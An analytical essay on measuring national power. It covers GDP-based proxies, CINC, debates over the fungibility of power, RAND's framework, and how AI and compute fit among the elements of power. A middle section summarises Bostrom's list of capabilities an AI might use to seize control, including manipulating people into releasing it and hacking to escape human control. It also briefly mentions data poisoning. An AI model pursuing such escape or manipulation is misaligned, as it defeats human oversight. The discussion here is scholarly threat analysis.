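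Reardon (2019) reviewed the article in *H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review 122*. International Security, which had published the article, printed Pomeroy and Beckley's *Correspondence* (2019), in which Caleb Pomeroy replied to the argument. In the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book, Emma Ashford praised the attention to costs but thought the framework had flaws of its own. She also found a gap between the evidence and the advice, because it is not obvious why the United States must go on containing China if China is as weak as Beckley calculates and its neighbours can block it without American help.

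The proxy also produces some odd rankings. In 2023, at market exchange rates, Switzerland produced about $0.9 trillion with nearly 9 million people, and India about $3.6 trillion with about 1.4 billion. The proxy therefore rates Switzerland about ten times as powerful as India. At purchasing power parity, India's GDP is about four times its market-rate figure, which multiplies its score by 16 and puts it ahead of Switzerland. The ranking therefore depends on which prices an analyst uses.

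Squaring GDP also squares any error in it. Kitchen describes how Nigeria's GDP rose by 89% overnight in 2014, when its statisticians changed how they calculated it. No serious scholar would conclude that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful, but a ranking by GDP would imply that. The proxy would multiply Nigeria's score by 1.89 × 1.89, or about 3.6.

Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz took the subtraction more literally in 2020, when they published estimates of what they call surplus domestic product. This is a country's GDP minus the cost of keeping its whole population at subsistence, which they set at a few dollars a day per person. If subsistence costs $3 a day, or $1,095 a year, consider two countries that each have a GDP of $200 billion. One has 100 million people and a GDP per person of $2,000, and the other has 5 million people and a GDP per person of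 $40,000. After subsistence, the populous country has about $90 billion left and the small one has about $195 billion. The small country therefore leads by a little more than 2 to 1, whereas the proxy would put it ahead by 20 to 1.

Both methods show that very poor, populous countries, such as China in the nineteenth century, were weaker than their size suggested. They give different results for China now. Subsistence takes only about 5% of output at an income of $20,000 a head, which China has passed at purchasing power parity. Deducting it leaves China with nearly all of its GDP and still ahead of the United States at those prices. The large American lead that Beckley finds therefore depends on heavier deductions, for schools, pensions, pollution, policing and bad investments. These costs are real, but the proxy assumes their size instead of measuring it. Some of them are also choices,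 since a government in a crisis can postpone pensions more easily than food.

### Letting the data choose the weights

CINC weights its six measures equally, a choice not based on evidence. To compare two states, scholars usually use a capability ratio, which is one state's score divided by the sum of both. With scores of 0.03 and 0.01, the stronger state's ratio is 0.75. Kenkel and Carroll, in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than random guessing.

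That finding is less favourable than Beckley's 64%, probably partly because the two tests measured different things. Most militarised disputes end without a clear winner, and a measure that picks the winner fairly often when there is one can still be poor at distinguishing victories from stalemates.

Kenkel and Carroll trained machine-learning models on past disputes, using the same material data that go into CINC. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score estimates the chance that each side will win and the chance that neither will. By their measure, it predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio. When they replaced the ratio with the score in 18 earlier studies, the fit usually improved.

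Part of CINC's weakness, then, comes from averaging rather than from what the Project counted. Steel may matter a great deal between two industrial neighbours in 1910 and hardly at all between two countries in 2010, but an equal-weighted average gives it the same weight in both cases. The new score also comes close to what Dahl and Baldwin asked for, since it is a probability for a named pair of states in one kind of contest. However, the models give no simple reason for their predictions, and because they were trained on military disputes, they offer little guidance on trade talks or on a kind of war that has not yet happened.

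Other researchers keep the single index and change what goes into it. The University of Denver's Korbel School publishes several alternatives to CINC and GDP, including a Global Power Index. The Modern War Institute's *In Defense of Bean Counting* (2023) argues that material measures remain an important guide to national power. The results above support that claim for forecasts across many conflicts, but they give less support for relying on material measures when deciding whether to start a particular one.

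Kitchen doubts that governments should use a national total at all. He accepts that aggregate measures give social scientists a baseline for studying the balance of power over long periods, but he calls it a "category mistake" to treat them as measures of a state's general ability to impose its will. Warships, diplomats and oil have no common unit, and most of these resources do not convert easily into one another. Deducting costs does not solve this problem, because a net total still adds unlike things together.

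He wants analysts to assess power one issue at a time. Adding up resources works best in economics, finance and technology, where most things have a price. Even within the military field, it is unclear how to combine ships, satellites and cyber forces without specifying the kind of war expected. Totals also don't show where an advantage lies. The United States has more military aircraft than the next five countries together, but its power over international payments comes from the central position of the dollar and of American-regulated banks, which a count of assets would leave out.

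Kitchen also warns that officials who receive a score may start trying to raise it. He recommends testing an apparent advantage with war games and other simulations, in which people play both sides and respond to each other over several rounds. A more powerful but less committed player may win the first round and then lose interest, while the weaker one keeps pursuing the issue.

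## Lists of AI capabilities set beside lists of national power

CINC counts people, steel and soldiers, and leaves out almost everything that depends on how well a state reasons and makes decisions. Writers on advanced AI, by contrast, tend to list cognitive capabilities such as planning or persuasion, and pay less attention to the resources those capabilities would draw on.

### Two lists of capabilities

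One of the best-known lists comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which names six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for a reading group on the book, explains what each would be for:

- Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent.
- Strategising: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
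- Social manipulation: winning support, and talking people into releasing it or doing what it wants.
- Hacking: stealing computers, money and infrastructure, or escaping human control.
- Technology research: creating weapons, surveillance and space transport.
- Economic productivity: earning money to spend on the takeover.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capability of the rest of civilisation. An AI system that hacked better than any human team would not qualify if the world's security engineers and their software could together match it.

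AI developers keep shorter lists to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, tracks three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Cybersecurity corresponds to Bostrom's hacking, and self-improvement to his intelligence amplification. Biological and chemical capability is a dangerous part of his technology research category. The 2023 version also tracked persuasion, which resembles Bostrom's social manipulation, but OpenAI moved it to other policies in 2025.

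OpenAI chose its capability categories based on the harm they could cause, and the ability to cause harm is narrower than power. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen raises the risk of mass death, but the novice may still find, as nuclear states have, that having such a weapon rarely lets them force others to meet their demands.

### Pairing the lists

The table pairs Morgenthau's nine elements with the closest capabilities from the two lists. Cognition might supply an element directly, multiply what already exists, acquire the element over time, or have little effect on it.

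| Morgenthau's element | Closest AI capability | What cognition could do |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | None | Little hold on territory or location |
| Natural resources | Technology research, economic productivity | Acquire over time, by finding or buying them |
| Industrial capacity | Economic productivity, technology research | Multiply existing factories; acquire new ones over time |
| Military preparedness | Strategising, hacking, technology research | Multiply the skill of existing forces; acquire equipment over time |
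| Population | None | Little hold on numbers, though machines may replace some workers |
| National character | None | Little hold |
| National morale | Social manipulation | Some hold on opinion, little on lasting loyalty |
| Quality of diplomacy | Strategising, social manipulation | Supply directly |
| Quality of government | Strategising | Supply planning directly; little hold on legitimacy |

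Diplomacy and planning are the elements of national power that AI comes closest to supplying directly, because the work consists largely of thinking, talking and writing. But a negotiator represents someone else, and the other side cannot tell from eloquence alone whether that party will keep a promise or carry out a threat.

In industry and the armed forces, better thinking helps only if there is something for it to improve. A good scheduling system can get more steel out of a mill, but it can't make steel without one. Building a mill takes money and time, and sometimes spending more doesn't shorten the time by much. CNAS (2026), an American defence think tank, reports that chip production has become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

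Legitimacy, the public's acceptance that a government has the right to rule, depends partly on how the rulers came to power. Persuasive messages can make a policy more popular, but citizens who discover that AI has been manipulating them may trust the government less.

Intelligence amplification has no direct counterpart in Morgenthau's list. States use schools, universities and better ministries to improve their ability to think, but none of his elements of national power can rewrite itself the way Bostrom imagines an AI could.

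### Skills without a stock

Morgenthau listed what an actor holds within a system of states. Each element exists in some amount, so an analyst can at least try to compare it with what rivals hold. Bostrom listed what an actor could do, but not the resources those skills would act on. In Cline's formula, most of Bostrom's superpowers would belong in the second bracket, with strategy and will. That bracket multiplies resources by at most 2, so an actor with no resources would still score zero.

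That comparison is somewhat unfair to Bostrom, because he included hacking and economic productivity partly as ways to acquire the resources in the first bracket. An actor that starts with nothing might steal or earn them, though how much it could acquire this way is a separate question.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that more intelligence necessarily brings more power. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase in brain size before humans evolved had no such effect, and asked whether a superintelligence might compare to people as an elephant compares to a mouse. Elephants have much larger brains than mice but have not built cities. Human power may depend as much on tools and knowledge accumulated over generations as on the abilities of any one brain.

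Lists of skills also don't subtract costs. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives an idea of how large those costs are. It measures computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated speed, and estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them at the end of 2025. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

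About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half to answering users. In Beckley's terms, 1.7 million is a gross figure, and the company had closer to 0.9 million for making better models. Answering users brings in revenue, but a chip doing that cannot train a model at the same time.

### How an innovation changes the list

Computing power, or compute, is the stock missing from Bostrom's list. In *National Power After AI*, written for a research centre at Georgetown University, Daniels and Chang (2021) treat it as a new element of national power, so their paper connects the two kinds of list. They start from Morgenthau's nine elements and argue that a major innovation changes such a list in three ways.

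New technology adds elements to national power. Railways made steel vital to states, the internal combustion engine did the same for oil, and nuclear weapons did so for uranium. Technology also changes how much existing elements matter. For example, navies and later ballistic missiles reduced the protection an ocean gave. Finally, technology changes the intermediate goals that states pursue to gain security and wealth. Before the Industrial Revolution, gains in farming and manufacturing were small, so conquest was a main way to get rich. Afterwards, a state could grow rich by raising productivity at home.

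Daniels and Chang take four new elements for AI from earlier writing: data, skilled researchers, compute, and organisations adapted to AI. They concentrate on the last two. A country needs compute in a usable form. Daniels and Chang point out that the American government's own supercomputers were often specialised for other work and restricted by security rules, so commercial cloud services might suit the government better. An adapted organisation keeps its data clean and labelled, and watches for "data poisoning", in which an enemy tampers with data to change what a system learns. Institutions often resist such changes. For example, the US Air Force preferred bombers to intercontinental missiles until President Eisenhower pressed it to adopt the missiles.

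Among the old elements of power, they expect population to matter less and scientists to matter more. Machines could take over routine work such as analysing satellite images, and planners might one day count autonomous systems and chips as they once counted recruits. AI tools would also make each scientist more productive. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, spares biologists many slow experiments. Countries with the most good scientists would therefore gain the most, just as a larger state in Cline's formula gains more from the same rise in its multiplier.

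These two forecasts assume that AI replaces soldiers and clerks but assists scientists. If AI systems came to do research largely on their own, a country's stock of scientists might matter less for the same reason as its population, and compute would matter more in their place.

The forecast about goals is the most speculative. More than 1.5% of East Germany's population worked for the secret police as employees or informers. Software that monitors messages and camera footage needs far fewer people, so Daniels and Chang think authoritarian rule could become cheaper and tempt more governments. They also suggest that China might decide that investing heavily in AI propaganda is its best way to absorb Taiwan. If such propaganda worked, AI would affect national morale more than the table indicates.

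They don't weight the items on their list, and they call their results a starting place. The list also doesn't subtract what a country needs to maintain its capabilities. For example, a country with a great deal of compute needs electricity to run it and money to replace it.

### Who holds the computing power

Their claim about compute is the easiest to check. In 2021 they named eleven countries as general leaders in the new elements: the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada, Taiwan, Israel, France, Germany and Russia. Compute is far more concentrated than that list suggests. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used data on about 500 systems and found that the United States and China together had about 90% of the total performance. Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in public supercomputing, had marginal shares, and the American total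 was 17 times that of the European Union. The data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing, so the exact shares are uncertain, but later estimates using other methods are similar.

One of those estimates, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), assigns chips to the companies that own them. Another, on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips ended up.

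| What the estimate measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of AI supercomputer performance, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | About 75% | About 15% |
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% |
| Ownership at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Over 70%, in five companies | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |

China's share varies by a factor of three depending on what an analyst counts. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their Chinese figures as lower bounds because they can include only verified systems. Smuggling explains some of the gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google's 5 million are roughly a quarter of the world total, so the total is near 20 million. Smuggled chips would then add about 3 percentage points to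 China's 5%, or 8 points at the top of the range, which would still not bring China near the United States.

China's position also shows how hard it can be to acquire a missing element, since money buys equipment over time only if someone will sell it or the buyer can learn to make it. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers. China also has a vast industrial base. But the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

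China trails the United States by less in AI models than in computing power. Segal counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The American lead over China was therefore less than 3 to 1 in models, against about 5 to 1 in supercomputer performance a few months later. Counting models is a crude measure because it treats small and large ones equally, but the comparison suggests that skill can make up for some missing equipment.

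Compute loses its value faster than territory. Epoch AI estimates on its *AI chips* page that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A country that bought the same amount every year would see its share of new compute fall by 60% in twelve months. Daniels and Chang cited a faster trend, in which the compute for the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than 11-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues put the growth at 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010.

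A state does not necessarily control the data centres on its soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of total investment. Among projects meant for AI, those operated by American companies made up 56% of investment, and the share may be higher because the researchers could not identify an operator for a quarter of the AI investment. If an American company runs a data centre in Norway, Norway can claim authority because the building stands there, and the United States can claim it because the company is American. Whose claim prevails depends on enforcement, existing treaties and the company's cooperation.

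The larger problem for a national inventory is that governments own little of this compute. By Pilz and colleagues' count, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The companies that use the compute may not own it, either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

A state can order its army to move, but it has to pay, regulate or bargain with a company to use its chips. Segal thinks China has an advantage because the Communist Party clearly directs its technology firms, even when the firms' interests differ from its own. He finds no settled balance between the government and technology firms in the United States. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. It designated the company a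 supply chain risk while Anthropic's model Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran.

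## How far one kind of power can substitute for another

A country short of AI chips may have plenty of oil, soldiers or friendly neighbours. Whether these can make up for the missing chips depends on their fungibility, the degree to which a resource useful for one purpose can serve others. Money in a market economy is the standard example, because the same hundred euros can buy a meal or a haircut, or go towards a bicycle.

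People use money both to exchange things and to compare things that otherwise have nothing in common. *Power analysis* (Guzzini, 2010) sets out the French thinker Raymond Aron's argument that nothing in world politics serves either purpose. Economists can put a household's competing wishes on one scale because everything it might buy has a price, but governments have no such scale for comparing warships, alliances and a widely spoken language.

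If country A has 10 points of naval strength and 2 of diplomacy, and country B has 4 and 7, their ranking depends on how much diplomacy is worth relative to naval strength. If a point of each is worth the same, A leads by 12 to 11. If a point of diplomacy is worth two points of naval strength, B leads by 18 to 14. Market prices show how much bread a car is worth, but diplomacy and naval strength have no market prices, so the analyst has to choose a rate. CINC's equal weights are one such choice.

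### Baldwin's case

Baldwin argued in 1979 that political resources are much less liquid than economic ones. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a government that can deter a nuclear attack has no similar way to turn that ability into, say, leadership of the developing countries. Baldwin's bridge-hand explanation of unrealized power depends on this difference, because holding the wrong cards would hardly matter if strength in one contest converted easily into strength in another.

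A change of setting can also make a resource harmful. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with a nuclear attack would certainly lose. Weapons suited to a first strike can weaken deterrence, because an enemy who fears losing its missiles on the ground has a reason to launch them early. In his later survey, Baldwin adds that arms that deter one country may start an arms race with another. Extra money can be left in the bank, but rivals react to a state's weapons even when it doesn't use them.

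Baldwin thought some political resources were more flexible than others. He expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to rank highest, because they are useful with most people on most issues, and hula hoops to rank low. He based this ranking on judgement rather than measurement, and doubted that scholars would agree on the full order. Even money buys less in politics than in shops. For example, when President Trump proposed buying Greenland in 2019, Denmark refused to discuss a price.

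Baldwin also cited the Arab oil embargo of 1973, which affected the foreign policy of the United States, a far stronger country. The embargo is awkward evidence for him because, although American military strength did not carry over to a dispute about oil, oil is an economic resource and it did carry over to diplomacy.

### Art's reply

Robert Art, a political scientist at Brandeis University, thought this view underrated armed force. In *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996), he argued that force affects nonmilitary matters through spillover and linkage.

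Spillover happens without bargaining, because a military deployment changes how safe people feel and therefore how they act on other matters. One of Art's examples was the American security guarantee to Western Europe and Japan after 1945. With American troops on the continent, France and its neighbours had less reason to fear a recovering Germany, so they were more willing to trade with it and join it in common institutions.

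In linkage, a state deliberately makes its military help depend on the other side's economic or diplomatic conduct. CNAS (2012), in a short account of Art's article, gives the example of Saudi Arabia, where the United States protects the ruling family and gains economically in return. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described one such gain. Soon after American-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia resisted pressure from other members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, to cut production and raise prices. American protection was probably not its only reason, because it had also gained customers when Iraqi and Kuwaiti exports stopped.

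Linkage can work without a common currency because it is a form of barter. Suppose a strong state gives up 3 to provide protection worth 10 to a weak state, and in return the weak state gives up 4 to provide a trade concession worth 5 to the strong one. The strong state gains 2 and the weak one gains 6. But barter works only when each side wants what the other has. If the weak state's dangerous neighbour collapses, protection may be worth only 1 to it, and it will no longer give up 4 in exchange. The strong state's army is as large as before, but it no longer helps in trade talks.

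The two American-led wars against Iraq show how much a country's ability to raise money with its military power can change. In 1991 other governments, chiefly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, contributed about $54 billion to a war that cost about $61 billion. In 2003 the United States had at least as large a military lead, but it paid for nearly all of the invasion because few other governments wanted the war.

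Some political results are hard to achieve by force, however much of it a state uses. *Grand strategy* (2025), published by Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, recalls that in 1993 Madeleine Albright asked General Colin Powell, about intervening in Bosnia, what the point was of having a superb military if the United States could not use it. NATO air strikes in 1995 did help to bring about a peace agreement in Bosnia, along with a Croatian and Bosnian ground offensive. American military superiority was much less effective after 2001, when the United States tried to replace hostile regimes with friendly democracies. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021, after twenty years of war.

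### What Art and Baldwin each granted

Baldwin replied to Art with *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999) in *Security Studies*, the journal that had published Art's article. Art answered in the same issue with *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999). One of their disputes was over whether power becomes more fungible as a state acquires more of it, as Art and Kenneth Waltz both held. Baldwin answered that rich people can buy more than poor people because they have more dollars, not because each dollar is more fungible. Fungibility concerns the uses of a given amount of a resource, so having more of a resource does not show that it is more fungible.

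Baldwin is right about the meaning of the word, but the distinction has little practical effect for a government with large amounts of every resource, because it can pick whichever one fits the occasion. It matters more for an actor that has a great deal of only one resource. A state that doubles its nuclear arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 2,000, for example, is unlikely to get better terms for its wheat.

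Baldwin and Art agreed on more than their exchange might suggest. Baldwin had said in 1979 that fungibility was a matter of degree, and he accepted that a state with more resources can influence more actors on more issues. Art considered wealth and political skill more versatile than force. He also accepted that nobody could measure capabilities precisely, and claimed only that leaders can sometimes roughly gauge one another's strength.

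They continued to disagree about what an analyst should assume before looking at a particular case. Baldwin thought scholars exaggerated fungibility so often that it was safer to assume little of it. In his later survey he still held that the argument from quantity rested either on confusion or on a logic that nobody had spelled out.

Guzzini sides with Baldwin. In *Power analysis*, he replies to Art that leaders can make rough comparisons only because they share a convention about what counts as strength, and any of them can challenge that convention. *On the measure of power and the power of measure* (Guzzini, 2009) adds that a general theory of linkage between issues would be circular. It would need a common measure for moving from one issue to another, but issues are separate because no such measure exists.

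This objection defeats a general theory of linkage but not Art's individual cases, since two governments can strike a bargain without agreeing on a universal exchange rate between kinds of power. His examples show that armies affect more than wars. But adding an army and an oil industry together requires knowing what one is worth in terms of the other, and his examples do not provide that.

### Is intelligence the exception?

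Menge, in *The role of power in social explanation*, argues that a general theory of power would need to identify a stable capacity, one that has the same kind of influence across a wide range of settings. He concludes that neither the ability to use force nor access to resources qualifies. Guzzini retells a story that helps explain why force fails the test. A sentry points a gun at an intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder cares more about getting in than about his life, the sentry can kill him but cannot make him obey.

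Intelligence, the ability to reason, learn and plan, looks like a better candidate for substituting for other kinds of power. Everything people do deliberately involves some thinking, including acquiring other resources. A trader with better judgement can turn a little money into more, and a general with a better plan can win with fewer troops. Human mental abilities also tend to be correlated, so someone who does well on a vocabulary test is likely to do well at arithmetic and puzzles.

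Software makes intelligence easier to redirect. A company running a capable AI model can move it from chemistry to tax law by changing the request, whereas a country cannot retrain a chemist as a tax lawyer in a week. The company can also start a second copy with the same skills. Running the model takes computing power, but it is still much closer to money than a warship is in how easily it can be switched between uses. Bostrom thought that an AI system good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire whichever other cognitive superpowers it lacked.

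Part of the argument's appeal comes from how people define intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Intelligence in this sense is fungible by definition, because an agent that solved every puzzle but achieved little else would not count as very intelligent. It does not follow from this definition that skills developers can train and test, such as proving theorems or writing code, would carry over to winning an election or running a port. Cline's formula had a similar problem when analysts inferred a country's will from the wars it had won. Analysts can test whether intelligence leads to success only if they measure the two separately.

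### Chapman's objection

Bostrom's comparison between humans and other animals seems to offer separate evidence, but David Chapman, a writer and former artificial intelligence researcher, disputes arguments of this kind in *Better without AI* (2023). He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that gave them much more power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, in which people pass on knowledge and improve it. He thinks the gains since the Industrial Revolution almost certainly did not come from greater innate intelligence either.

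Chapman's account of early humans goes too far. Long before farming, people controlled fire, hunted large animals with spears and spread from Africa to Australia, none of which chimpanzees did. His point about timing is stronger. People with brains much like ours lived for about 200,000 years before anyone built a city, so innate ability alone cannot explain cities. But chimpanzees accumulated very little over the same period, so ability mattered too. Intelligence and culture were complements, and each needed the other to be productive.

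An AI system trained on a large share of what people have written starts with much of that culture, so it would not have to wait as long as humans did. This weakens the analogy between AI and early humans. But people do not write down everything they know. Much of what makes a chip factory work lies in its machines and in the habits of the people who run them, and reading every manual would not provide either.

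### Access, trust and specific results

Thinking has an effect only when somebody acts on it, and acting requires access. In 2007 Garry Kasparov, who had been world chess champion for fifteen years, tried to run for president of Russia. The rules required him to hold a nominating meeting of at least 500 supporters, and he withdrew because his campaign could not rent a hall. Chess is a narrow skill, but a candidate with much broader intelligence would still have needed a hall.

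Intelligence also depends on trust in a way that money does not. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at a maternity clinic in Vienna, worked out that doctors were carrying a deadly fever to their patients, and he had the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate among mothers fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many senior doctors still rejected his conclusion, though it was right and the figures were striking, and he lost his post two years later. He explained his work badly and was slow to publish it, so a more persuasive man might have done better.

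A seller will accept a banknote from a stranger, but a stranger's advice is worth little until the listener can check it or has another reason to believe it. Intelligence should therefore work most like money where other people can easily check what it produces. Software is one example, since a customer can run a program to see if it works. Advice about a war is harder to check because a government cannot fight the same war twice to compare the results.

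Almost every factory uses electricity, but owning a power station is not enough to make a vaccine. Intelligence is also a general input, but its results are specific, such as a protein's structure, a bid for a contract or a timetable for one port. A team that discovers a protein's structure cannot use it directly in a border dispute. The team would first have to sell or trade the discovery, and the ordinary limits on converting one kind of power into another would then apply.

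Someone who thinks intelligence is uniquely fungible could point out that it helps at every stage, including selling, but it helps some stages much more than others. If a project needs ten weeks of thinking and ten weeks of waiting for cells to grow, thinking a hundred times faster cuts the total from 20 weeks to just over ten. A clever enough planner might find a way to avoid the wait, but that depends on the cells as well as the planning.

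### Intelligence, income and leadership

Researchers have measured how far people's intelligence converts into other advantages. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Tarmo Strenze, 2007) combined studies that tested people and then followed their education, jobs and incomes. *Intelligence and Leadership* (Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples relating intelligence to who became a leader or how well leaders did.

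Both give their results as correlations, which run from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that someone who scores above average on intelligence is also above average on the outcome. If intelligence scores carried no information about the outcome, the chance would be 50%. The calculation assumes that intelligence scores and outcomes both follow bell-shaped curves.

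| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Chance that an above-average scorer is above average on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Education (Strenze) | 0.56 | 69% |
| Occupational status (Strenze) | 0.43 | 64% |
| Income (Strenze) | 0.20 | 56% |
| Leadership (Judge and colleagues) | 0.27 | 59% |

Intelligence is most strongly related to success in education, where teachers set and mark mental tasks, and least strongly to income, which also depends on family, choice of work and luck. Using the best studies, Strenze found a correlation of 0.23 between intelligence and income, and found that intelligence did not predict success overwhelmingly better than parents' social position did.

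The figure for leadership is well below the figure of about 0.5 from an influential earlier review, even after corrections for imperfect tests and for the narrow range of people in many samples. Judge and colleagues also found that intelligence was more closely related to leadership when leaders were under little stress and when they gave clear directions. Leaders may need spare attention and some authority before their ideas are of much use.

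Even a small correlation can matter a great deal at the extremes. If intelligence and income had a correlation of 0.20, a person of average intelligence would have about a 0.9% chance of being in the top 1% of earners. A person in roughly the top 2% for intelligence would have about a 2.5% chance, which is nearly three times as high but still small.

More intelligence may even be a disadvantage when it separates leaders from the people they lead. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested 379 middle managers in 30 countries and asked their colleagues to rate how they led. Ratings rose with the manager's IQ up to about 120 and then fell. Simonton had predicted such a peak at about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, partly because he expected followers to find it harder to understand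 someone much more intelligent than they are.

The study measured what colleagues thought of the managers' behaviour, not how their companies performed. The evidence for the fall also comes from the minority of managers who scored above 120. Even so, the fall fits Baldwin's warning that a resource can become a liability when the setting changes.

### Why the human range cannot settle it

These studies do not show that much greater intelligence would bring little extra power. Nearly all the people in them had brains of the same general design, spoke a language and had grown up with the same accumulated culture. Correlations are weaker among people who differ little. Height is probably a poor predictor of scoring among professional basketball players, even though they would easily beat a team of ten-year-olds.

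IQ is also the wrong kind of scale for extrapolation. Testers assign scores by ranking people against the rest of the population, so a score of 140 means only that few people do better, not that someone has twice the ability of a person with 70. Extending the line from Strenze's data therefore can't predict an AI system's income, and the peak in ratings at 120 doesn't show that colleagues would rate such a system badly. An AI system might explain itself in terms its listeners understood, which some clever managers fail to do.

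The studies also compare individuals, who each have one body and 24 hours in a day, so they provide no evidence about what happens when someone makes ten thousand copies of a good analyst and sets them to work on the same problem. Income and leadership are partly matters of rank. If everyone became cleverer overnight, the same number of people would hold the top jobs and the correlation between intelligence and income among citizens could stay at 0.20, but the country might still be richer and better armed.

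## Conversion capability in RAND's framework for postindustrial power

Whether a country's knowledge makes it richer or better armed depends on how its firms, government and armed forces use it. Tellis and colleagues set out the steps in this process in their 2000 study. US Army intelligence had asked them how to judge national power as computers and networks changed economies and warfare, and above all wanted to recognise a future rival to the United States early.

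RAND's framework defines national power as a country's capacity "to pursue strategic goals through purposeful action" and examines it at three levels. National resources are what a country has to work with, national performance is how well its government and society use them, and military capability is the final product.

### Why they wanted a new framework

The Soviet collapse and Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War persuaded Tellis and colleagues that the older indices could not distinguish truly powerful countries from apparently powerful ones. An apparently powerful country has large forces and perhaps modern weapons, but nobody knows how well its troops can use them, and its economy and government may not be able to sustain a long contest.

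The RAND researchers criticized most earlier indices of national power for counting things that mattered in the industrial age, such as steel, fuel and food stocks. Most also treated a country as a container of resources and ignored how its government and society worked. The indices also ranked countries, which gives an intelligence analyst little insight into why any one country is strong.

Richard Merritt and Dina Zinnes had compared the indices and found that those with many variables ranked countries much as those with only one did, so they considered the extra data wasted effort. This agreement does not show that the rankings were right, because a big country has more of almost everything anyone might count, and all the indices could misjudge it in the same way.

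### National resources

| Resource | What it covers | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The most advanced technologies, which in 2000 meant mainly information and communications | Domestic production, foreign-owned plants, access through trade, research |
| Enterprise | Inventing things, turning inventions into products, and spreading them | Research spending, patents, share of patents that reach manufacture |
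| Human resources | Education and skills | School and university enrolment, degrees in mathematics, science and engineering |
| Financial resources | Capital available for investment | Savings, output per head, growth of leading industries |
| Physical resources | Food, energy and critical minerals | Domestic supply, reliability of foreign suppliers in a crisis |

The framework separates enterprise from technology because an invention has no economic effect until somebody makes and uses it. In their handbook for analysts, Tellis and colleagues suggest counting the patents that foreign inventors obtain in the United States, because patent laws differ between countries and inventors everywhere want protection in the richest market.

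Most items on this list involve knowledge. Tellis and colleagues argued that a country that leads in a new industry earns unusually high profits for a while and can spend them on armed forces, which then protect its position. But the lead fades as rivals copy the innovation. Even an inventive society needs a reasonably efficient government to turn its advances into national power.

### National performance

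The second level has three parts: external constraints, infrastructural capacity and ideational resources.

External constraints are the pressures that push a government to build up its power, such as strong enemies, interests abroad or territorial ambitions. Israel and New Zealand both have modern economies and well-educated people, but Israel has much stronger armed forces, largely because it has had hostile neighbours. Threats also use up resources, so Beckley deducts security costs. A hostile neighbour therefore counts as a stimulus in RAND's framework and an expense in Beckley's, and its net effect has to be judged case by case.

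Infrastructural capacity is a government's ability to set goals and carry them out. Goals are easier to set when a country's elites agree. Tax collection is one measure of whether the government can carry them out. An analyst divides the revenue a government collects by the amount expected based on similar countries. If it collects 18% of output and similar countries collect 24%, the ratio is 0.75. The share of revenue from direct taxes matters too, because an income tax requires records on millions of people, while a customs duty needs only officials at the ports.

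A low tax ratio may reflect a choice rather than weakness. Britain and later the United States became extremely powerful even though their governments had limited control over society. Tellis and colleagues recognised this and concluded that a country needs only a "minimally effective" state, but they did not say where that minimum lies.

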